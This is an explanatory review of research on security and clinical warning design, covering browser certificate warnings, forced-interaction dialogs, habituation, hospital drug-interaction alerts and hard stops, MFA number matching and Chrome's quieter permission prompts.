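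This is the most direct evidence that people often have reasons, including bad ones, for ignoring browser warnings. It comes from browsers whose designers had spent several years improving their warnings, which may be why it disagrees with older studies. It can't rule out that habituation contributed, because people seldom notice habituation in themselves, and someone who clicked automatically may still give a sensible explanation when surveyed. To find out how often that happens, researchers would need to combine survey questions with a measure of attention, such as how long each person spent on the warning before clicking.

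## Making people read or act before they can proceed

People dismiss warnings both by reflex and for reasons of their own, so many designers have stopped relying on persuasion and instead require a deliberate act before people can proceed. The designs range from a less visible "proceed" link to alerts that block an order outright. Most of them change what people do but improve understanding much less, and the most forceful clinical version delayed treatment for patients who needed it.

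### Clearer wording and a safer default

The mildest approach leaves people free to proceed but makes the safe choice easier. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. They replaced a technical text about untrusted certificates with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. The old layout had given the two choices equal prominence. In the new one, the safe choice was a bright blue button, and people had to click "Advanced" to see the link for proceeding.

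For a month in the summer of 2014, Chrome randomly assigned some users of its pre-release versions to see one of four warnings. Each warning appeared more than 4,000 times.

| Wording | Layout | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording alone raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The new layout added another 26 points. The layout clearly accounted for most of the increase, though the wording may also have helped once the layout had made people stop. No group saw the old wording in the new layout, so this wasn't tested. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. This is encouraging, but most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so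 it is weak evidence about warnings that people see every day.

The new text hardly improved understanding. The researchers collected 7,537 answers to short survey questions about the old text, the new text and the texts of three other browsers. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked getting malware or having a hacker read the email, which is the correct answer. 49.2% answered correctly with the new text, about what guessing would produce, compared with 37.7% with the old one. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, 18% correctly chose bank statements, and most thought that everything on the list was at risk, including the documents on their own computer.

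The redesign therefore led more people to heed the warnings. Whether that made them safer depends on how many of the warnings were real, which the experiment could not measure. If nearly all certificate warnings are false alarms, as Herley argued, most of the additional people who heeded them were turning away from legitimate sites. Some people may also have missed the hidden link and opened the page in another browser. Felt and colleagues watched Chrome's help forum for complaints from people who could not find the link and saw none, but people who switched browsers would have had no reason to complain.

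### Tracing, typing and waiting

A stronger design disables the risky button until the user has done something with the important part of the message. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several such dialogs. One made the user drag the cursor across the key words from left to right. Another made the user retype them, with pasting disabled so that nobody could copy the words without reading them. A third highlighted the words and made the user wait five seconds. The obstacle appeared only when someone moved the cursor towards the risky button, so cancelling was always quick.

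In the first experiment, the researchers hid their purpose by paying people to review three online games. They secretly ran the third game's site, which asked to install a piece of Microsoft software. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft" for half the participants and as "Miicr0s0ft" for the rest, with an extra "i" and zeros in place of the two o's. In all, 2,277 people reached the dialog. Afterwards they tried to pick the publisher's name from a list.

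| Dialog | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from the impostor | Installed from the impostor and couldn't identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| Key words in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Drag across the words | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Wait five seconds | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Retype the words | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the plain dialog, the publisher's name made almost no difference to what people did. The other dialogs roughly halved installations from the impostor while discouraging few people from the genuine software, which is what a good warning should do. (The result for dragging alone was not statistically significant.)

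The last column shows the difference between attention and understanding. Retyping nearly eliminated installations by people who hadn't noticed the name, but about a third of participants still installed the impostor's software. Of those 31 people, 23 could identify the odd name afterwards. In pilot studies, people who noticed the name and installed the software anyway often explained that their antivirus software would protect them. The other eight could not identify the name they had just typed, so typing evidently forces people to look at each letter but not to think about what the letters mean.

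The second experiment used the same ruse with a game that asked for access either to a website cookie, which is harmless, or to every file on the computer. Only 573 people reached the dialog, and the drawbacks were more visible. Retyping reduced the share of people who granted access to all their files from half with the plain dialog to 2 of 28, but it also reduced approval of the harmless request from 57% to 7 of 30. A ten-second wait cut both kinds of approval to about a fifth. Much of the apparent gain in safety came from people giving up, which a designer who measured only refusals of the dangerous request would have missed.

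### After many repetitions

These participants saw one dialog each, so the results don't measure habituation. The third experiment in the same paper tested it directly. Participants had five minutes to dismiss as many copies of a dialog as they could by clicking "Yes", while a line of text counted how many they had dismissed. Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to click "No" and finish early. Only 14% of people with the plain dialog obeyed the first time the instruction appeared, compared with 58% for dragging, 59% for waiting and 73% for retyping.

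Yellow text on black, which had worked well on people seeing it for the first time, scored only 15%. Making the text more striking seems to become less effective with repetition, while making people interact with it stays largely effective. Annoyance may explain some of the gap, since people annoyed by the forced step had more reason to try "No" as soon as that button became active, whether or not they had read the instruction.

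A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied how many times a dialog was repeated before its text changed. For the two dialogs that made people handle the text itself, by dragging or retyping, more repetition did not reduce the share who noticed the change. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) then reran the experiment with the original software, using only the plain and dragging dialogs.

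| Share who obeyed the new instruction at once | After 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, original | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| Plain, rerun | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| Dragging, original | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Dragging, rerun | 55% | 44% | 37% |

The rerun confirmed that dragging works better than a plain dialog at every level of repetition, but not that it resists habituation. The share of people who noticed with dragging fell by 18 percentage points, and a simple comparison of the first and last groups gives a p-value of about 0.015. Dragging probably slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

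The first column shows that even after a single earlier dialog, between half and three-quarters of people with the plain version missed the instruction. Repetition made this worse but can't be the whole cause. The participants had been told to work fast, and many presumably skipped a line that looked unimportant from the start.

Dragging also gets faster with practice. In the rerun, the typical participant took 32 seconds over the first dragging dialog, most of it spent learning what to do, and under 5 seconds by the twentieth, compared with about 2 seconds for the plain dialog. The remaining difference of 2.7 seconds would add up to about 45 minutes a year for a clinician who gets 1,000 alerts. According to Busse and colleagues, retyping did not get faster, and many people found it annoying.

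### Giving the answer a consequence

In all these experiments a careless click cost the participant little or nothing. Busse and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 1,236 people in which mistakes could cost money. Each dialog stood in front of an inspirational quotation and stated who had signed it. In two of the three payment groups, participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for opening each quotation signed by the University of Bonn, up to 50 cents. If they opened one signed by "Unknown", they lost everything they had earned so far. (The researchers later offered everyone the full bonus.)

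The prospect of losing money lowered the rate of wrong clicks by 12 to 14 percentage points. Having seen twenty earlier dialogs rather than one raised it by 16 points. Dragging made no clear difference to people who had seen only one or three dialogs, but after twenty it cancelled nearly all of the increase. This supports the idea that a forced step mainly protects against the effects of repetition, and that people who have something to lose are more careful even without one. People who had lost more money at their first mistake also tended to be more careful afterwards, though the correlation was weak (0.13).

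Audited dialogs use social consequences instead of money. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) built an email program that asked people why they wanted to open a risky attachment and told them that others would read their answers and could suspend anyone who gave a poor justification. The warning was meant to discourage false answers, since people who have read the question can still choose whichever reply opens the file. In laboratory tests, users took fewer unjustified risks with audited dialogs than with dialogs that only changed their form, and accepted justified risks about as often.

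An audit gives people a reason to read as well as an obstacle, so it could counter deliberate carelessness as well as habit. But somebody has to read the answers, and Busse and colleagues consider this extra work unrealistic for much of ordinary internet use. Audits might be more practical in a workplace that already reviews risky decisions, particularly if auditors check only a sample, but they would probably become less effective if employees noticed that nobody followed up.

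### Alerts that clinicians have to answer

Hospitals have used forced responses for years with little testing. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022) reviewed 60 articles on what makes clinicians accept drug alerts. Only nine reported what happened after someone deliberately changed the alerts.

One of the clearest comparisons is *Randomized Comparison of Electronic Health Record Alert Types in Eliciting Responses*, which studied an alert that asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a cancer patient died within six months. The alert prompted only those who answered "no" to discuss the patient's wishes for care and consider a palliative referral. Depending on the last digit of the patient's record number, clinicians had to answer when they opened the chart, had to answer before they could close it, or saw an optional banner in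 the sidebar.

| | On opening | Before closing | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a "yes" or "no" answer | 94.8% | 90.1% | 19.7% |
| Visits where the clinician first put the question off | 31.7% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| "No" answers per 100 visits | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Requiring an answer produced far more answers and identified two to four times as many patients who might die soon. That suggests clinicians thought about the question, because answering "no" created work. But the three groups of patients should have been about equally ill, so the gap between 10 and 6 means the timing of the question affected the answer. The researchers suspect that clinicians were less willing to flag a patient who might already have gone home. If so, some clinicians answered "yes" at closing time because it was a convenient way to finish.

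Requiring a response may have even less effect when the clinician already has a drug in mind. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an ordinary passive alert with one that clinicians had to answer. Both warned against combining warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians who had to answer were no less likely to prescribe the two together.

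When a doctor at a hospital in Sapporo, Japan, orders two drugs whose official labelling advises against combining them, the software blocks the order until the doctor enters a password and selects a reason. The password changes daily, and only the hospital's pharmacists can supply it. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) covers a year of these alerts. Merging repeats for the same doctor, patient and drug pair left 170 alerts. Doctors cancelled 59 of the orders (34.7%) and obtained a password for the other 111 (65.3%).

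Nasuhara and colleagues conclude that all 111 overrides were made knowingly. This seems right, because a doctor who has contacted a pharmacist for a password cannot have overridden the alert by reflex, although the system did not record whether the pharmacist explained the danger or just read out the password. The result is evidence that override rates can stay high even when habit and inattention play little part. Doctors were also selective: they overrode 35 of 43 alerts about combining statins with fibrates, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats, but cancelled 10 of 17 about an iron supplement and a remedy for diarrhoea.

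The patients' records showed no harm from the overridden combinations up to 28 months later. With 111 cases, that is still compatible with a true harm rate of almost 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 59 cancellations would have happened with a simple alert and no password.

The software displayed 1,449 alerts to produce the 170 decisions, so the burden on doctors was larger than the number of decisions suggests. This was partly because doctors unfamiliar with the software clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert, but this cancelled the drug and they had to order it again. Doctors also had to select a reason, but the hospital learned almost nothing from this because nearly all of them chose "others". They took the trouble to get the password because the order could not proceed without it, whereas the software accepted any reason.

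### A near-hard stop for warfarin

The best test of a hard stop, an alert that nobody can click away, took place at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. It concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin. Pharmacists already telephoned any clinician who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

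The researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to a new alert and 986 to the existing practice. The alert stated that combining warfarin with the antibiotic was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians who wanted to prescribe warfarin to a patient on the antibiotic were told to stop the antibiotic first, and if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic, they had to call the pharmacy. The software accepted only one exception, preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, so the researchers call the alert a "nearly" hard stop.

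The hospitals' ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers checked for problems every month.

An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not order the same drug again within ten minutes. Clinicians did not reorder after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group, where the software silently recorded when an alert would have appeared. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 67% to 95.5%). Most trials of alerts have found far smaller effects.

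Only 100 of the 1,971 clinicians ever triggered an alert, and the 342 alerts concerned just 96 patients, so the result is less precise than the number of clinicians suggests. The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the new alert, because a pharmacist's phone call that came after half an hour and stopped the combination would have counted as a failure.

Then the monthly checks turned up four patients whose treatment the alert had disrupted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and one critically ill patient never received it as a preventive measure. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The ethics board, which had worried that clinicians without the alert would be worse off, stopped the trial about six months after it began, a few weeks before its planned end.

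Accounts differ on whether the alert hurt anyone. A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the hospitals' parent organisation, reported that none of the four came to harm. But Brian Strom, who led the trial, said in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* that "putting it in place actually hurt people". He may have meant that the missed treatment put the patients at risk, even if they came to no harm.

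The trial did not count bleeding, so it can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. A rough calculation gives an idea of what that would depend on. The alert prevented reordering in about 44 more cases per 100 than the phone calls did, or about 85 of the 194. With nearly four alerts per patient, that might mean 23 patients spared the combination, against four whose treatment it disrupted. If a serious bleed is ten times as bad as a delay of this kind, the alert was worthwhile so long as the combination would have caused a bleed in more than about 1.7% of those patients:

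4 / (23 × 10) ≈ 0.017

If the two are equally bad, the risk would have to exceed 17%. The board had to decide without knowing either number, and it could see the four delays but not any bleeds that had been prevented.

The four cases also show how clinicians can comply with an alert instead of using their judgement. The alert offered a way to get urgent treatment, and at least some of these clinicians should have used it. They may not have realised that their patient qualified, or may have taken "completely prohibited" literally. A soft alert lets too many dangerous orders through, but a clinician who has good reason to ignore it can do so easily. A hard stop makes that difficult, even when a patient urgently needs the treatment.

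### Forced steps as habits

People may learn to perform the required act as thoughtlessly as they once clicked "OK", and there is some evidence for this. In the Philadelphia trial, the share of successful alerts was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. The clinicians can't have stopped noticing the alert, since it blocked the order every time. More likely they learned how to deal with it, or those who encountered it later had better reasons to insist on the order. The decline could also be partly due to chance, since so few clinicians were involved.

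An act probably becomes automatic sooner if the same act always works. Choosing "others" works for every drug pair. Dragging the cursor across a line works whatever the line says, which may be why its advantage shrank in the 2019 rerun. Retyping works only if the user copies the current text, and Busse and colleagues report that in the 2014 study the share of users who noticed the change rose with repetition. That fits the earlier account of habit, since no fixed response can form when the correct one changes each time.

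People also look for ways around an obstacle, and the harder it is, the more effort a workaround is worth. In one laboratory study cited by Felt and colleagues, participants faced with Firefox's certificate warning, which took four clicks to pass, asked whether they could use another browser. In the prognosis study, clinicians could postpone the question with a button marked "Show me this next time", which the researchers say is also popular on more than 20 other alerts at their institution. Clinicians could get past the Philadelphia alert without speaking to anyone by claiming to be preventing pneumonia. They gave that reason only seven times, so false claims of this kind can't have been common, perhaps because the claim would have appeared in the patient's record under their name.

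### Typing a number to sign in

Many companies ask employees to confirm each login on their phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. In the simplest version, the phone shows a request and the employee taps "Approve". Attackers who have the password can keep trying to log in until the employee taps by reflex, by mistake or to make the requests stop. In September 2022, an attacker got into Uber's systems after a contractor received repeated requests and accepted one.

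Repetition helps the attacker even if people are careful. If an employee has a 1% chance of approving any single false request, the chance of at least one approval in 50 requests is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Number matching removes the "Approve" button. The login screen shows a number, usually two digits, and the employee has to type it into the phone. When an attacker is logging in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the employee doesn't have it. Microsoft made number matching mandatory for approval requests in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

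Number matching resembles the retyping dialog, but a person can copy the text in that dialog without thinking, because everything needed to proceed is on the screen. With number matching, an inattentive employee who wants to approve the attacker's login doesn't have the number and can only guess it, with odds of about one in a hundred. The protection against this particular attack therefore doesn't depend on the employee's attention or understanding, and number matching doesn't improve either.

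Controlled trials of number matching seem to be lacking, so the case for it rests on how it works. A count of break-ins before and after its introduction would be hard to interpret because attackers change their methods. They can phone the employee, pose as the IT department and read out the number. They can also set up a fake login page that shows the real number, so the employee sees it where he expects to and types it in. Both methods take more work than sending requests all night, which is an improvement. But they deceive the employee about whose login it is, so even an employee who is paying full attention may type the number.

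## Showing fewer warnings, at better moments

Systems can show fewer warnings, so that a larger share of them are right, and interrupt people only for the worst dangers. Some real dangers then no longer trigger a warning. In the best trial of this approach, patients in intensive care received about 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Results were weaker at two American hospitals that stopped showing their less serious alerts, where clinicians still overrode about nine in ten of the remaining alerts.

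### What a filter has to achieve

Suppose a hospital switches off some of its alerts. Call an alert true if it concerns a real danger to the patient. Let h₀ be the share of true alerts that clinicians heeded before the change, h₁ the share they heed afterwards, and r the share of true alerts that still appear. The change prevents more harm only if

r · h₁ > h₀

If the filter drops one true alert in five, r is 0.8, and clinicians have to heed the remaining true alerts 25% more often to heed as many as before, for example 25% of the time instead of 20%. The inequality gives all dangers equal weight, so a hospital can do better than it implies by dropping only alerts about milder dangers. It also leaves out the time clinicians save, which is a benefit even if they heed the remaining alerts no more often.

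### Nine intensive care units

Patients in intensive care take many drugs at once, but staff watch them continuously and can often manage a combination that would be dangerous at home. Many standard alerts are therefore of little use there. Bakker, Klopotowska and Dongelmans (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, tested a shorter list of alerts in nine Dutch units. According to the trial's published plan (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019), a panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists chose the drug interactions for the list. They included an interaction if doctors should always avoid the combination or if it called for more than the usual monitoring.

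The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all units start with the old arrangement and switch to the new one at different times, in random order. One unit was due to switch each month. Researchers can then compare each unit before and after its switch, and compare units that have switched with units that haven't yet. The second comparison helps separate the effect of the alerts from other changes in prescribing over the year. The researchers preferred this design partly because they thought it unethical to take alerts away from units that already used them.

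The analysis covered 9,887 patients. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations under the old arrangement and 26.2 with the tailored alerts. The raw difference was 26%, but the two groups came from different mixes of units and months. After adjusting for this and for differences between patients, the researchers estimated a fall of 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). They had planned the trial around a fall of 20%, which is outside that interval.

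This is better evidence than most studies of alerts provide, because the researchers counted what patients received instead of what doctors clicked. A doctor can cancel an order after an alert and enter it again an hour later, or override the alert and then decide not to give the drug. But high-risk combinations don't always injure patients. A 12% fall from 35.6 is about four fewer combinations per 1,000 administrations, and most of those four patients might have come to no harm anyway.

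It is less clear that removing alerts produced the benefit. Five of the units had used interaction alerts for years, so the trial took some of theirs away. The other four had no such alerts before, so the trial gave them new ones. If the units were equal in size and the change did nothing at all in the first five, a 27% fall in the other four would be enough to produce the overall result:

(5 × 0% + 4 × 27%) / 9 = 12%

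A fall of 27% would be large but not implausible, since the trial's plan cites reductions of 15% to 29% from earlier computer-based measures. Every unit also received training on the new alerts and two reports comparing its record with those of the other units, both of which may have made doctors more careful. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving intensive care doctors a short list of relevant alerts, but weaker evidence that doctors who already see a long list will respond better to a shorter one. Even if the five units didn't improve, though, removing many alerts without giving patients more high-risk drug combinations would be worthwhile.

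### Making serious alerts look and act differently

A hospital can keep all its alerts but treat them differently according to severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts over a year at two academic hospitals that used the same software to detect interactions. One hospital blocked the most severe combinations and displayed other alerts according to their severity, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity.

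| Alerts that clinicians accepted | Severity levels | No severity levels |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% doesn't show that clinicians paid attention, because a hard stop leaves them no choice. The second row is more informative because clinicians at both hospitals could override those alerts. They may have paid more attention when the form of an alert showed how serious it was. But the researchers didn't assign the designs at random, and the hospitals may also have differed in many other ways.

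Severity seems to matter less when it is only a label. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes an outpatient study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. In the same study, clinicians who had used the system for longer were somewhat more likely to accept alerts. This is the opposite of what habituation would cause, but it may be because clinicians who found the alerts useful kept using the system.

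Experts also disagree on what counts as severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels to use or what to call them. Companies that sell interaction databases usually know nothing about the individual patient, so they have to rate each drug combination for a generic one. One expert on the panel thought an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk.

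Overrides can be justified even when the list of alerts is well chosen. Nidhi Shah and colleagues studied selective alerts in primary care in 2006. A US government summary of their work, *Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*, lists clinicians' reasons for overriding the alerts that remained. The most common were that they were switching the patient from one drug to the other (42%) and that the patient was on long-term treatment with both (21%).

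### A hospital that changed its software

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston spent two decades refining its own alert system, the one with three levels of severity described earlier. On 31 May 2015 it replaced that system with a commercial one from Epic and a standard interaction database, which it barely customised. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) compared the last six months of the old system with the first six of the new one in the hospital's outpatient clinics. In March 2016 the hospital hid the mildest alerts unless a clinician asked to see them, which allowed a second comparison.

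| | Old system | New system | New system, mildest alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive interaction alerts per 100 orders | about 2 | about 11 | about 5 |
| Drug alerts of all kinds per 100 orders | about 9 | about 36 | about 28 |
| Most severe interaction alerts accepted | 100% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Middle-level interaction alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% | 9.2% |

The larger database must explain part of the collapse, since clinicians have good reason to override alerts that don't matter. But they also became less likely to accept alerts about the same drug pairs. The drop was clearest for pairs that the old system had blocked. For five of these, the old system produced 172 alerts and stopped every order. The new system produced 173, of which clinicians accepted 28 and overrode 145, although an expert panel had decided that nobody should ever combine these drugs.

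The fall is harder to interpret for the middle level. Across the six pairs that most often triggered these alerts in the old system, the acceptance rate fell by about 70%, from 27% to 8%. But the number of accepted alerts fell by only about a third, from 682 to 463, because the new system produced more than twice as many alerts for the same pairs. Wright and colleagues could not explain such changes. If the new system repeated its alerts more often for the same patient, each ignored repeat would lower the acceptance rate without putting anyone in more danger. But repeated alerts can't be the whole explanation, because for two of the pairs, which combined warfarin with an antibiotic, the number of alerts fell and acceptances fell by more than half.

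Hiding the mildest alerts directly tested whether clinicians respond better when they see fewer. It halved the number of interaction alerts but raised acceptance by only two to four percentage points. By the inequality above, this would still have prevented more harm if the hidden alerts included less than about a quarter of the true ones, which is plausible because they were the mildest. Wright and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue is real but that other changes mattered more. However, the test was rather weak, because clinicians still saw three times as many drug alerts of all kinds as under the old system, and those who had learned to distrust the alerts might need longer than six months to change their minds.

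The new system also differed in three aspects of its design:

- It had no hard stops, and severity affected only an alert's colour, icon and label.
- Alerts appeared when the clinician signed the finished orders, whereas the old system had shown them as soon as the clinician chose a drug.
- Clinicians could override a whole batch of alerts with one click and without giving a reason.

Wright and colleagues think that the loss of clear severity levels mattered most. They base this on Paterno's results, which they describe as the effect of adding severity levels to an earlier version of the clinics' own system. But Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals' inpatient systems over the same period. A before-and-after study in the same clinics would have been much stronger support, because the clinicians and patients would have been largely the same. The explanation may still be right, but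 the evidence doesn't establish which of the three design changes made things worse.

### Why a higher acceptance rate can mislead

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore made a similar change in January 2014, when it stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before with the five months after. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Clinicians cancelled 5.3% of the orders that triggered an alert before the change and 7.4% after it.

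To see which alerts clinicians were responding to, the researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one alert. For these orders, acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% (398 of 19,217) before the change to 3.9% (175 of 4,461) after it, but clinicians may not have changed their behaviour. Removing alerts with a low acceptance rate raises the average even if clinicians treat the remaining alerts as before. If clinicians had also accepted 175 of 4,461 severe alerts before the change, the other 223 acceptances would have come from about 14,750 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they had been able to compare severe alerts alone.

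After the change, clinicians cancelled 223 fewer orders in response to a single interaction alert, and nobody checked how many of those cancellations had protected a patient. The hospital had hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to its other alerts, but they didn't. Acceptance of alerts about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. If overload had been the main problem, both should have risen. One possible reason they didn't is that duplicate alerts were still very common, partly because the software made no exception for drugs that doctors routinely reorder within a day.

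Some filters remove true alerts without making the rest more reliable. The Bayview paper describes a study of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, a measurement on the electrocardiogram. Restricting alerts to the drugs most clearly known to do this would have missed more than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous rhythm, without raising the share of alerts that were correct. A list of drugs leaves out the patient's other risks, which also matter.

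A milder option is to make an alert passive, so that it appears without interrupting, but clinicians may then ignore it. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to interruptive reminders about helping patients stop smoking than to passive ones. The paper suggests limiting how often a postponed reminder returns, for example to two or three times per visit. All the studies of passive alerts in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* had positive results, but none was a randomised trial.

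### Filtering by what is known about the patient

Sorting alerts by severity alone still leaves many false alarms. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found that doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, had classed as "very severe". One cause of false alarms was that the software did not use patients' QT measurements, so it warned about a risk to the heart's rhythm even when a recent test was reassuring.

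A better filter would also need to check what the doctor has already done. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, reviewers judged that only one alert in eleven required action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant to the patient or about a problem the doctor was already handling. Software could recognise some of these cases from a recent blood test or a reduced dose.

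Using patient data in this way is already common. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, 18 looked at ways to reduce alert fatigue. The usual methods were to select alerts by severity or relevance and to take account of the patient's details and test results. The filter still needs a threshold, and *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* cites work suggesting that choosing it well matters as much as having an accurate database.

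A machine-learning model that sets the threshold by predicting which alerts doctors will override could hide important ones, because an override may be a mistake. If doctors habitually dismiss the alert about a dangerous drug combination, a model trained on their clicks would learn to hide that alert. Training the model on experts' judgements of each case would avoid this, but such judgements are expensive and, as noted earlier, differ widely between review teams.

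Another idea is to show fewer alerts to experienced doctors, who know the common drug interactions. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* repeats a warning by van der Sijs and colleagues that experts also forget and get distracted. An alert is useful to them as a reminder, even when it contains nothing new.

### Quieter requests in Chrome

Browsers can filter prompts more freely because a mistake usually does little harm. Many websites ask for permission to send notifications, which appear on the user's screen even when the site is closed. In March 2020 these requests made up 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome, and users granted only 10% on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. *“Shhh...be quiet!”* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Google designed a quieter request. On a computer it is a crossed-out bell in the address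 bar, and on a phone a small strip that doesn't block the page.

In early tests of five designs for a quieter request, the rate at which users granted permission fell by 79% to 98%. Some of the users who no longer granted it had perhaps been clicking "Allow" just to get rid of the prompt, but many may have wanted the notifications and missed the request. Google therefore used the quieter request only for sites whose requests most users refused, and for users who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days. It then compared this targeted approach with the ordinary prompt in a ten-day experiment with more than 40 million users.

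| Average per user | Desktop, ordinary | Desktop, targeted | Android, ordinary | Android, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 10% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Denied | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

On Android, many users who would have had to refuse a request could now ignore it, and only slightly fewer users granted one. The drop in grants looks larger for websites, whose average grant rate on Android fell from 29.8% to 27.1%, a relative drop of 9%. The experiment shows that a filter can spare people many unwanted decisions, but not that they read the remaining prompts more carefully.

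If Chrome quietened a site's requests for everyone, it would have no data on whether users would accept the ordinary prompt. It therefore keeps showing that prompt to a random 30% of the site's visitors, and stops quietening the site's requests if those visitors no longer refuse it so often. A hospital that switches off an alert similarly loses data on how doctors would respond to it. It could keep showing the alert for a small random sample of orders, or have a pharmacist review some of the orders that would have triggered it.

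The first version reached few people, so Google later replaced the rule about three refusals with a machine-learning model. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which uses a person's recent responses to prompts, the type of permission, the type of device and whether the person had just clicked or typed on the page. Chrome applies it only to people who have seen at least four ordinary prompts in the past 28 days. In June 2023 Chrome used the model for 43% of notification requests on desktop computers and quietened 96% of those.

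Harbach and colleagues report that more than 99% of the model's decisions to quieten a request were right. This figure probably flatters the model. It appears to count a decision as right whenever the user did not go on to grant permission, but the quiet design itself makes people less likely to do so. In a survey of 13,100 users, 51% said they had not noticed the quietened request. If the quiet design suppresses 79% of grants, as it did in the early desktop test, and 1% of users still grant permission, then the share who would have granted it through an ordinary prompt is

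1% / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 4.8%

That would still be just within the 5% error rate Google aimed for. Of the people surveyed, 84% found the quietening at least moderately helpful. Chrome can also learn from users' choices more safely than a hospital can, because people who don't want notifications are rarely wrong about that. BetaNews' *Google is cutting off noisy websites in Chrome* reports that Chrome also withdraws notification permission from sites a user no longer engages with. Fewer than 1% of notifications receive any response.

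### Choosing the moment

A warning can fail the first time someone sees it if it arrives while they are busy. People do worse at even simple tasks when they attempt two at once, an effect psychologists call dual-task interference. The two main explanations are that the tasks share a limited mental capacity, or that both need a mental process that can handle only one at a time, so the second task is delayed or done less well.

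In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) tested this with security warnings. People in a brain scanner had to hold information in mind and also respond to permission warnings, which required them to recall what they had learned about security. When a warning interrupted the memory task, activity fell substantially in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in recalling facts. The size of the drop predicted how often people disregarded the warnings. When the warning came immediately after the memory task, activity was about the same as when people responded to a warning alone.

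This is stronger evidence than a scan alone because it is linked to behaviour. A second experiment, an online test of a browser warning, found that people disregarded the warning less when it appeared at a quieter moment. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, good moments include the end of a video, the wait for a page to load and the end of a website visit. Interruptions also harm the work they interrupt. Bilogrevic and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people made twice as many errors when interrupted during a task as when interrupted between tasks.

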